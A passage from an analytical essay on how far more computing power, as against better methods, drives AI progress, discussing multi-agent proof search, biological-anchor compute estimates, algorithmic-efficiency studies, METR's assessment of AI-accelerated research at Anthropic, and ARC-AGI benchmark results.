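4. The researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

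Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours did about 100 years of work in total. They produced some 130 billion tokens, and according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The effort used little compute compared with training. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token (OpenAI hasn't published the number), writing 130 billion tokens takes about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Reading the messages would add to this, perhaps several times over. Even so, 10^32 FLOP would be enough for tens of millions of efforts of the same size.

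It is hard to say how much of the success came from the number of agents. The model was considerably more capable than any OpenAI had released, and the company replaced it with a better version partway through. People also chose which problem to concentrate on and decided when to share ideas between groups. OpenAI hasn't reported what 100 agents, or 10,000 copies of an older model, would have done with the same help.

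Credit is also disputed. OpenAI began work after hearing a rumour that it later traced to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely.

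When copies work independently, simple arithmetic shows what more of them can do. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at a problem has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts will produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a billion, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly fail, but 10 billion will almost certainly produce a success. The extra attempts help only if someone or something can recognise a right answer, as Lean does when it checks a proof. The copies of the model must also try different things. If they all share a blind spot that rules out the right answer, the chance of success is zero however many copies there are. Agents that share partial results can do better than the same number working independently, because one agent can finish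 what another began.

Genewein and colleagues point out that running more instances of a model does not make any one of them more intelligent. Together, though, the instances could form an organisation far more capable than any one member, much as a university can do research that no single professor could. Whether this brings AI closer to genuine intelligence depends on what "closer" means, because a larger team of agents can come closer to matching human achievements without learning any faster or understanding any more. More hardware also doesn't solve the separate problem of how to organise such teams well.

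They list six advantages of digital intelligence over the biological kind that grow with more or faster compute:

- **Input and output speed.** A language model can already take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing speed.** More power lets a system think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- **Working memory and memorisation.** A system can hold far more in mind than a person can, and memorise large parts of the internet.
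- **Independence from particular hardware.** A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- **Copying without loss.** A copy includes everything the original has learned, and operators can start, pause or restore copies as they need them.
- **Sharing of experience.** One instance can learn from records of what another did, and identical instances can even pool the adjustments to their parameters.

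Faster thinking and a larger memory could improve a single system's reasoning. Any digital computer, however slow, can copy a system or move it to another machine, and more power mainly makes these abilities more useful. Genewein and colleagues also mention a possible drawback, an idea they credit to the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People can take in and pass on information only slowly, and this may force them to form compact, abstract models of the world. A machine without this limit might never need to form such models.

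### The same work for a millionth of the price

A millionfold increase could also come from the same work getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues multiply a 1.5-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar by a roughly threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models, and round the result down to four. At that rate, the same work would cost about a millionth as much after ten years (4^10 = 1,048,576). Computing work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. If the Navier–Stokes effort cost $3 million, repeating it in 2036 would cost about $3.

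The estimate doesn't depend on investment continuing to grow, and developers' prices for a given level of performance have recently fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. But the estimate applies only to things AI can already do. The best models may need more compute as they improve, and competing users, such as attackers and defenders of computer networks, may have to pay for the best. Cheaper copies of today's models would change the economy even if no model ever became more intelligent, so Genewein and colleagues treat this separately from further progress in ability.

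### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a post on LessWrong, asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude.) In the story, a "Compute Fairy" makes all computers a trillion times faster in 2016, and memory and communication improve to match. By 2020, developers who would have spent 10^23 FLOP on a model such as GPT-3 can spend 10^35. Kokotajlo described five projects:

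- **OmegaStar** is a larger version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. It has a network the size of a human brain and learns 30,000 different video games, as well as predicting text, images and video.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** begins with a language model of 10^17 parameters, trained on the world's text, audio and video. Calls to the model then form a bureaucracy in which some split a task into parts, others do the parts and others combine the results. Each bureaucracy runs for 100 million calls, and an evolutionary search keeps the ones that work best.
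- **Crystal Nights** repeats evolution in a simulated world, where the experimenters breed creatures for intelligence.
- **Skunkworks** designs machines by simulating each candidate in great detail, varying the best ones and repeating the process.
- **Neuromorph** simulates a scanned human brain, fills in the unknown details at random, and searches for variations that learn to behave intelligently.

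Kokotajlo estimated a 90 per cent chance that this would produce transformative AI by the end of 2020. He used "transformative" to mean a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

A million times more computing power would be 10^29 FLOP starting from 2020 levels, or 10^32 FLOP starting from today's. The table scales each project down to both budgets.

| Project | With 10^35 FLOP | With 10^32 FLOP | With 10^29 FLOP |
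| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmegaStar | Brain-sized network, 30,000 games | Brain-sized network, about 100 games | Smaller network only |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Model and data nearly a million times GPT-3's | About 10,000 times, with compute left for the search | About 500 times |
| Crystal Nights | Must be a million times more efficient than evolution | A billion times | A trillion times |
| Skunkworks | Simulations a million times more detailed, a million designs | The same detail, 1,000 designs | The same detail, one design |
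| Neuromorph | 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains | 3,000 generations of 3,000 brains | 100 generations of 100 brains |

With a million times today's compute, every project except Crystal Nights remains possible in some form. Kokotajlo later wrote that he could have made much the same point with six orders of magnitude more compute than in 2020, though not with three. His point is most plausible for Amp(GPT-7) and least plausible for Crystal Nights, which would depend on an enormous improvement over nature.

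A critical reviewer commenting beneath the post welcomed the question but objected that the examples "describe inputs, not outcomes." The reviewer also asked why 50,000 generations of bureaucracies should be enough when 1,600 were not, and what anyone would get in return. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more fully that the designs would work. He had left this out partly for lack of space and partly because he was uneasy about publishing plans for powerful AI.

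He did give a reason for Amp(GPT-7), but later research contradicts it. He expected its loss to be about a quarter of GPT-3's, based on the scaling laws of 2020. The later formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives GPT-3 a loss of about 2.00 and has a floor of 1.69, so no increase in size and data could reduce the loss by more than 16 per cent. Even the version for 10^32 FLOP would need about ten times the world's stock of good public text. The bureaucracy now looks much more plausible than the loss estimate. OpenAI's agents divided up a problem, passed messages and built on one another's results without needing a model anywhere near 10^17 parameters.

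Neuromorph is the clearest sign that compute may not be the obstacle. Simulating one brain for a year would take about 10^25 FLOP by Kokotajlo's estimate, a tenth of a large training run today. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. With the same compute per neuron, simulating 100 generations of 100 worms, each living for a day, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, less than training AlexNet took. Scientists had that much compute long before 2021, but they still had no convincing simulated worm because they didn't know enough about how its neurons work.

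### Six biological anchors

Kokotajlo was responding to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, that estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of the time. Since nobody could calculate this directly, Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called "anchors", which Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report. The table gives the median estimate for each anchor and the weight Cotra put on it. She kept the remaining 10 per cent of the weight for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low.

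| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight | Does 10^32 FLOP reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | Yes, 10,000 times over |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% | Just |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | No, 10 times too little |
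| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 10^34 | 30% | No, 100 times too little |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 15% | No, 100,000 times too little |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | No, a billion times too little |

Cotra's lifetime figure is far above the 10^24 operations that Carlsmith's middle estimate implies, because it allows for machines learning less efficiently than people do. The three neural-network anchors differ in how much experience a system needs to show whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback at once, while a system that learns to run a company might get it only after months. The evolution figure is especially rough, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in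 the Biological Anchors Report* proposes 1.79 × 10^40 instead, which is still far out of reach.

The comparison becomes more favourable if it allows for progress since 2020. If methods have tripled in efficiency each year for six years, 10^32 FLOP today is equivalent to about 7 × 10^34 FLOP then. That also exceeds the genome and medium-horizon anchors, and almost reaches 10^35, the median of Cotra's combined estimate. Her estimate would then give a millionfold increase from today nearly an even chance of being enough, without any further ideas.

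The main objection is that a compute total means little when nobody knows the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with a challenge, quoted by Scott Alexander in *Bio Anchors*, to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program, but only 2006 technology. That is three or four doublings, roughly what steady progress in methods would be worth over the decade before AlphaGo. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train deep networks, and the extra compute wouldn't have made up for what they didn't know. The brain's compute total has the same problem. *Biological Anchors* points out that a machine might need less compute than a brain, because engineers can improve on blind evolution, or more, because much of biology is still beyond them.

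Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replies that Cotra's approach has held up, although he had found it deeply unintuitive. Since 2020, AI has improved largely through giant data centres, and people have been able to measure improvements in methods as multiples of compute, without needing a wholly different approach. He now thinks the forecast dates, with a median around 2050, are too late, but he doesn't attribute this to the anchors.

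Six years of steady progress are good evidence that methods and compute can substitute for each other while researchers are refining an approach that works. Yudkowsky's example is about the time before they have one, which Alexander's reply does not cover. Even within those six years, reasoning models fit the pattern poorly. The first of them took about 1 per cent more compute to train than the models they came from, so anyone counting only training FLOP would have expected almost no change.

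## How much of AI's progress has come from better methods?

Computers and AI methods have improved together for decades, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed. The most direct test is to run a new program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one. Chess suits this test well because old programs still run and any two can play each other.

### New programs on old computers

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) tested Stockfish 8, a leading chess program that played at about 3,400 Elo on 2020 hardware. He limited it to the computation that a 300-megahertz Pentium II, a desktop chip from 1997, could have done in the same time. It still played at about 3,000, above the highest rating any human has reached. IBM had needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimates that Stockfish would have matched Kasparov even on a 100-megahertz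 486 chip, which was available in 1994. He calls this a hardware overhang, a period when computers are fast enough for a task but nobody has written a good enough program, and estimates that in chess it lasted about ten years.

Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) measures how much extra computing power an old chess program needs to match a newer one. The 2013 version of Stockfish, a chess program, needed 32 times more computing power to match the 2021 version. Over the same period, the number of positions a good home computer could examine each second grew about eightfold. Hippke concludes that compute explains 30 to 50 per cent of the improvement over those years. Counting in doublings gives a similar answer. Hardware supplied three doublings (2^3 = 8) and better software was worth five (2^5 = 32), so hardware's share was three-eighths, or about 38 per cent.

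Hippke's estimate of compute's share is much lower than the 88 per cent in Thompson and colleagues' chess data. The figures cover different years, since Thompson and colleagues' records go back to 1957, but the gap suggests that part of their 88 per cent was due to better software.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had about 1,000 neurons and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels by 16. In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), Andrej Karpathy, a former research scientist at OpenAI, rebuilt the network from the original paper and trained it on a laptop about 3,000 times faster than LeCun's team had. He then kept the same images but added techniques from the intervening 33 years. These included a better way of adjusting the parameters, small random shifts of the images, and switching off random neurons during training so that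 the network couldn't rely too heavily on any of them. The error rate fell by about 60 per cent, from roughly 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

Better methods help when the data and the size of the network stay the same. They helped Karpathy's network read digits more accurately, but it could still do nothing else. By 2022, the largest networks and datasets had become about 100 million times larger, and no known technique would have enabled a network of 1,000 neurons to hold a conversation.

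### Estimating progress in language models

Training a huge language model with out-of-date methods, just to see how badly it does, would waste a great deal of money. Researchers therefore estimate algorithmic progress from models that already exist. If a model from 2022 reaches the same loss as one from 2020 with a tenth of the compute, methods have improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2 times a year. Few pairs of models match that neatly, so researchers fit a formula to many models at once and let the release date count as extra compute:

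effective compute = C × 2^(t/h)

C is the compute the developer actually used, t is the time since a starting date, and h is the time better methods take to double the value of each operation.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI applied this approach to the losses of 231 language models from 2012 onwards. They found that h was about 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The introduction of the transformer equalled almost two years of progress at this rate, and Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on balancing model size against the amount of training text equalled 8 to 16 months.

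They also found that more compute and training text accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. The share due to algorithms had fallen since about 2018, when developers began to scale up their models faster. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) used models' scores on many tests to place them on a common scale of capability, and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability was falling about sixfold a year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies.

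One exception is an experiment on small models by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so the combined reduction was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

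| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy tests, 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss of 231 models since 2012 | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on many tests | 6 |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | Probably each company's best models, a year apart | 10 |

These figures differ partly because they measure different things and cover different periods. Some leave out everything after pretraining. The figures are also sensitive to statistical assumptions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of these assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

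Much of what is called "algorithmic progress" may also come from better text. If a formula includes only a model's size, the amount of text and the date, any gain from better text shows up as an effect of the date. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, about 9 billion tokens in the public version that Patel and Han used. By 2025 public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate models to pick out the pages most likely to improve a language model. Patel and Han's figure of 12.0 may overstate how much text quality matters for the largest models, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality.

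### Improvements that need scale

The size of the models may be the most important reason for the disagreement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual inventions behind a gain that earlier work had put at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main inventions from small models to measure how much each contributed. These inventions accounted for a gain of less than tenfold, and others described in published work accounted for a further gain of less than tenfold. Combined, that explains less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain in small models.

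They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the network design that transformers largely replaced, at several scales. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased, so their advantage kept growing. By extrapolating that trend to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Many of the other inventions helped about equally at every scale they tested. Most of the measured progress therefore came from very few ideas, whose value depended on how much compute developers had.

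Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a smaller example. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory a transformer needs to keep track of earlier text. Researchers first tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, and saw little benefit. It became valuable when models grew large enough to run short of memory.

This makes it impossible to divide the credit cleanly between compute and ideas. Suppose that a new method is worth 8 times more compute than the old one at 10^19 FLOP, and that its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase. At 10^25 FLOP, after a millionfold increase in compute, it is worth 512 times. A developer who moves from the old method at 10^19 to the new one at 10^25 has gained as much as the old method would have gained from 512 million times more compute. There are two equally valid ways to divide this up:

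1. Add the compute first. The old method gets a million times more, and switching to the new method then multiplies that by 512. In factors of ten, the method's share of the total is 31 per cent.
2. Change the method first. At the small scale it is worth only 8 times, and the extra compute does the rest. The method's share is now 10 per cent.

The 2024 study's percentages are Shapley values, which average the contribution over the possible orders. In this example, the average is 21 per cent. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't give a true share. Most of the method's value comes from combining it with compute, and the developer would lose that part without either one.

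Davidson gives a made-up example of how this could inflate the figures that companies use. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, methods seem to have improved about threefold. But part of that gain might appear only at the larger scale. To find out, the company would have to train a model with its new methods and the old 10^25 FLOP. If that model matched what 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP used to achieve, the gain at the old scale would be 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the distortion is small when a company compares its methods every few months, but it can be enormous across a decade in which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, as in Gundlach's study.

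Patel and Han point out that many inventions let developers use more compute than they otherwise could, a benefit these estimates miss. As models grow, the adjustments to their parameters can explode or shrink to nothing, memory runs out, and training becomes impractically slow. A technique that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small model, but without it a large one might never finish training.

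The same effect weakens any simple argument that AI lacks ideas rather than computing power. An idea that would work well at 10^32 FLOP may already exist in a paper that reported disappointing results at 10^19. The neural networks of the 1980s were in roughly that position for years before AlexNet. Today's best methods could equally stop working long before 10^32 FLOP, and developers would then need new ones just to use the extra power.

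### Stronger models with less than 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws and has published Anthropic's loss curve, has unusually good data on this question. He wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI's capabilities over the past few years. His evidence was that most of that year's Claude models, including some that were the most capable of their time, used less than 10^26 FLOP.

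Rough arithmetic shows how this can be true even though the 2024 study attributed most of the progress to compute. In the roughly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, training compute grew about 70-fold. If methods improved threefold a year, they contributed a factor of about 27, less than compute did. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so a Claude model of 2026 that used less than 10^26 had at most five times as much. Over those three years, methods would again have contributed a factor of about 27, much more than compute did. The two models come from different companies, but the balance clearly depends on how fast developers are scaling up compute.

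Anthropic may not be typical either. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their figures. Anthropic also hasn't published a breakdown of which methods produced the gains.

Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains that developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan even thinks a company might stay among the leaders without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. A model with a small final run may still have taken a lot of compute to develop, because finding the methods that made it efficient may have required thousands of earlier runs.

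### Using compute to find methods

Chess programmers have worked this way for years. Stockfish's developers test a change by having volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the old version and the new one, and they keep the change only if the new version wins often enough. Later hardware therefore helped produce the program that could have beaten Kasparov on a 1994 chip.

AI companies do the same with training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that the two inputs depend on each other. Without experiments nobody can tell the good ideas from the bad ones, and without people to propose ideas the machines have nothing useful to test. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

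rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of AI systems as well as people. The two exponents add to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate. Ten times more labour alone multiplies the rate by about 3.5 (10^0.55), and ten times more compute alone multiplies it by about 2.8 (10^0.45).

With the same labour, a million times more research compute would multiply the rate of progress by (10^6)^0.45 = 10^2.7, or about 500. A year's worth of progress would take less than 18 hours. If methods now improve threefold a year, they would improve by a factor of 3^500, or about 10^239, in the first year.

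That absurd result shows that the formula is being used far outside its range, since Greenblatt's exponents describe modest changes around the present mix of people and machines. The formula also gives only the initial rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so a burst of discoveries uses up the easy ones sooner. The formula also lets compute replace labour without limit, but a team of 100 people given a million times more compute would soon run out of well-designed experiments, and the extra machines would sit idle or repeat similar tests.

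The 500-fold estimate could also be too pessimistic. If AI agents can do the researchers' work, more compute also provides more labour. With both inputs a million times larger, the formula gives a millionfold increase. People disagree sharply about how far this process could go. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* contrasts two views. Some people expect AI systems to find better algorithms that produce still better AI systems, compressing years of progress into one. Others expect harder problems or a shortage of compute to stop this.

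But even a small part of the 500-fold increase would matter. 10^32 FLOP would be enough for a single training run or for a million experiments, each as large as a typical frontier run today. Researchers could test ideas at full size instead of guessing from small models, and would find methods like multi-query attention much sooner. This is close to what Moravec hoped for in 1976. The extra experiments help only if researchers can tell whether an idea is an improvement. That is easy for loss or a mathematics test, but much harder for a quality that nobody knows how to measure.

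### Why did Anthropic speed up?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study, between August and October 2026, in which a small team from METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied test results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

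The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

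If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten times because ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

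That calculation depends on compute for experiments staying the same, which Tadepalli doubts. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to give them more machines. Suppose AI multiplies labour by K and Anthropic also multiplies research compute by K. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with 55 per cent of the effect (in logarithms) due to labour and 45 per cent due to compute. If we apply this split to METR's 80 per cent, 44 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI and 36 per cent to research compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, since compute for final runs and compute for experiments can grow at different rates.

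Tadepalli shows that Anthropic had a reason to increase its research compute, but not that it did so. Chips for experiments must be bought or diverted from training and serving customers. The staff's reports also fit poorly with his assumption. If labour and research compute had both grown twelvefold, the formula would predict twelve times faster progress in methods, far more than Cotra infers from METR's estimate. Perhaps the staff exaggerated, research compute lagged behind labour, or the remaining improvements were harder to find. METR's figure could also be right in a different sense. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made compute more useful, AI was the original cause of the growth in both labour and compute.

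Another explanation may matter more than either of these. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the gain from reasoning training later than OpenAI, which would explain a twofold acceleration without any help from AI researchers. This would also fit the drop to 1.4 when METR included other companies, because a company that is catching up speeds up more than the industry does. The best evidence for choosing between these explanations is probably in the part of the report that Anthropic redacted.

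## Do today's methods lack something that more computing power cannot supply?

Several prominent AI researchers think current methods lack an ability that running them on more powerful machines would not supply, though they name different ones. Most of them also want plenty of computing power for their own approaches, so they disagree with believers in scale mainly about which methods to run with it.

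Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that running a poor algorithm on a faster computer only produces the wrong answer sooner. He thinks software is holding AI back, and that nobody knows how to make a machine really intelligent "even if it were the size of the universe". In 2025 he told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him.

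The LessWrong post *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* describes an algorithm for which Russell is clearly right. A lookup table stores every passage in its training text along with the word that most often came next, and can only guess when given a passage it hasn't stored. With enough text and storage, it would eventually predict as well as anything could. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000^n possible passages of n tokens, so a table a million times larger covers passages only about 1.3 tokens longer. Showing that a method improves with scale therefore isn't enough, because the improvement also has to be achievable with resources someone could obtain.

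Language models do far better because they learn patterns that carry over to new passages. Training is also a search for a better algorithm, and Russell says faster machines speed up experiments. His argument shows that some methods are hopeless at any realistic scale. To show that language models are among them, a critic has to name something the models can't learn.

### Chollet's puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a former Google researcher, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. He built a test of this ability, now called ARC-AGI-1, which consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to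 a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers are little help.

Chollet estimated in 2025 that developers had scaled up base models about 50,000-fold since 2019, while scores had risen only from 0 to about 10 per cent. If each tenfold increase kept adding the same number of points, a millionfold increase would add about 13.

In December 2024 an early version of o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times more test-time compute. It had trained on some of the public puzzles, and the larger run cost about $4,500 a puzzle. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance and credited the method: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." A year later GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher for about $12 a puzzle. The cost fell largely because the model made fewer attempts in parallel.

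Chollet and the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, have since released two harder versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored only 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an AI system into a simple game with no instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1 per cent on it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest results for both tests.

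| Test | Early scores | Later scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3: 0%; GPT-4o: 5% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026: 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | o3: about 3%; best contest entry of 2025: 24% | Best contest entry of 2026: 91% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7: below 1% | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup: 81%; GPT-6.2 Astra, special setup: 100% |

Growth in training compute can't explain the last row, because at fourfold a year, compute grows less than threefold in nine months. Part of the explanation is how the test lets a model remember. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the special setup also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old moves instead of deleting them, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score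 on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent without any change to the model. The model also wrote a sixth as much.

Very small systems have done surprisingly well on the puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single gaming chip. Even at the chip's top speed, that is about 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of what GPT-4 took. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes software that uses no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Neither system could hold a conversation, but their results suggest that the old base models failed because they used the wrong method, not because they were too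 small.

The best contest entries in 2026 were built from large models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started with an open language model with 176 billion parameters and shrank it to fit the contest's hardware. Several copies of the model write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another copy inspects their solutions. The system scored 87 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, running on four modest chips for twelve hours. Frieder attributes this result to a combination of many design and training choices.

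Chollet was right that pretraining has a weakness, but the test he designed to expose it is now nearly solved by systems still built around a pretrained language model. ARC Prize (2025) still held that AGI needs new ideas. The foundation is now building ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can both apply known ideas and invent new ones. It has always described the series as a search for whatever people can still do and AI can't, though a sceptic could object that it is changing the standard now that AI has nearly met it.

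### The words a child hears

Ilya Sutskever, who helped train AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, was an early believer in scale. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, while another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. Days later he clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but "something important will continue to be missing".

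The amount of text that models need supports him. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the estimate used in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on that little text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many.

More compute, spent in the usual way, makes this ratio worse, because developers increase the text along with the model. They could spend it all on a larger model instead, since larger models learn more from each token. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a limit on how much text this could save:

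1. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier worked example used 1.8 × 10^13 tokens, and its loss was 0.115 above the floor.
2. For an infinitely large model the size term is zero, so the data term alone can equal 0.115.
3. Solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.115 gives D = 4.9 × 10^12 tokens.

An infinitely large model would thus need 3.7 times less text to predict equally well, or about eight times less with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants. These formulas are unreliable this far beyond the data they were fitted to, but a factor of eight is so far below 100,000 that closing the gap would take a better way of learning.

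Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputes the comparison. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he placed pretraining somewhere between a person's learning and human evolution, because a model starts with random numbers, whereas a child's brain already has a great deal of structure. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, points out that children also learn by looking. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, or roughly 10^14 bytes in all, which is as much data as the text used to train a large model.

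Neither reply solves the problem. Children born blind learn to speak on nearly the usual schedule, so vision can't make up for most of the missing words. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store what a language model learns from the internet. Evolution may instead have given us a better method of learning, which is what Sutskever thinks AI lacks.

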